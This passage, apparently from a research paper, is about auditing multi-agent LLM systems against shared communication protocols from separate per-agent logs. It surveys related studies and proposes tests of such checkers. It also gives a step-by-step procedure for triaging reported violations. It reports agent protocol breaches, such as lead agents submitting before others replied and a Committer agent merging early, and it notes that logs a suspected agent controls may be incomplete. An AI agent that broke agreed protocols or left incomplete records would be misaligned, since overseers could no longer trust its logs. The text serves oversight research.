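- Albayaydh and Zhao checked messages between negotiating agents one at a time, before delivery.
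- Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents*, took agents for three enterprises through one collaboration from start to finish and independently checked the business outcome. The agents worked from a shared agreement, and the check concerned that outcome rather than the order of events in separate logs.
- Sikaroudi enforced a protocol on one agent at a time.

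Shekkizhar and colleagues have the most suitable data. Their agents had private files and tools, a host relayed every message between them, and the logs are public. They didn't check the logs against a global protocol, but some of their cases look like joint failures. In one security exercise, the incident commander and the forensics agent each filed a valid record, but they named different causes for the same incident. This resembles the two-deployer run, in which each pair of agents deployed a permitted version but the versions didn't match.

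A researcher could write a protocol for one of these scenarios, give a checker only the agents' separate logs, and use the host's record to see what happened. This would show how often logs that each fit the protocol alone fail to fit it when combined, and how often the checker passes a run in which the actual order of events broke the protocol. Lead agents often submitted their work before other agents had replied, and did so more often in larger teams, so a rule against this should produce enough violations to study. But most of these violations would be visible in the lead's own log, so the test would also need rules that link events in different agents' logs.

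Researchers could run an easier test on the MAST traces. They could split each trace into a log per agent, hide the overall order from the checker, and compare the verdict with the original. Recovering the logs may take work. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) notes that agent frameworks use different formats and may not record explicitly who communicates with whom.

### Working through a reported violation

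Without such tests, nobody knows what share of reported violations are real. An auditor should investigate each reported violation and rule out the innocent explanations first, since most are quick to check.

1. **Labelling.** Find the nearest allowed run and read the original text of every message where the logs differ from it. If a label is wrong, correct it at both ends and run the check again.

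2. **Matching.** Confirm that all the logs belong to the same session, that the set includes every subagent, and that each receipt is paired with the right send. Look for retries that the auditor counted as new messages. Then repeat the check.

3. **Lost records.** Repeat the check under the most generous assumption about missing records that the evidence allows. If the result becomes inconclusive, look for the missing event in a source that the suspected agent doesn't control, such as a broker's log.

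4. **A protocol that is too strict.** Ask what the broken rule was for, and whether the run achieved that purpose anyway. If it did, as when clear merely reaches Committer before pass, the rule needs correcting, not the agent. Also check which version of the protocol each agent was following. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe a delivery that a road closure delays. The logistics company may record a new date while the buyer still judges lateness by the old one. Under their scheme, the old terms apply until every required company has confirmed the same new ones.

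Software can help find rules that are too strict. In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) have a language model turn a written manual into a set of checks and, independently, into a model of what the manual allows. A solver then looks for runs on which the two disagree. If the model of the manual allows a run that only one check rejects, that check may be too strict. They used this method to produce 285 single-agent tasks, but an auditor could compare a protocol with its written policy in the same way.

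5. **An agent at fault.** If the violation remains, establish what each agent knew when it acted. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that failed runs often finish without any error signal, and that language models acting as judges can disagree about the cause even when they see the same output and the same correct answer. The text that went into the agent's model is better evidence than a judge's opinion of the result.

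In version 2, for example, an early merge after a needs-clearance message would normally be Committer's own mistake. But if compaction had removed that message from the model's input, the fault would be in the software around the model.
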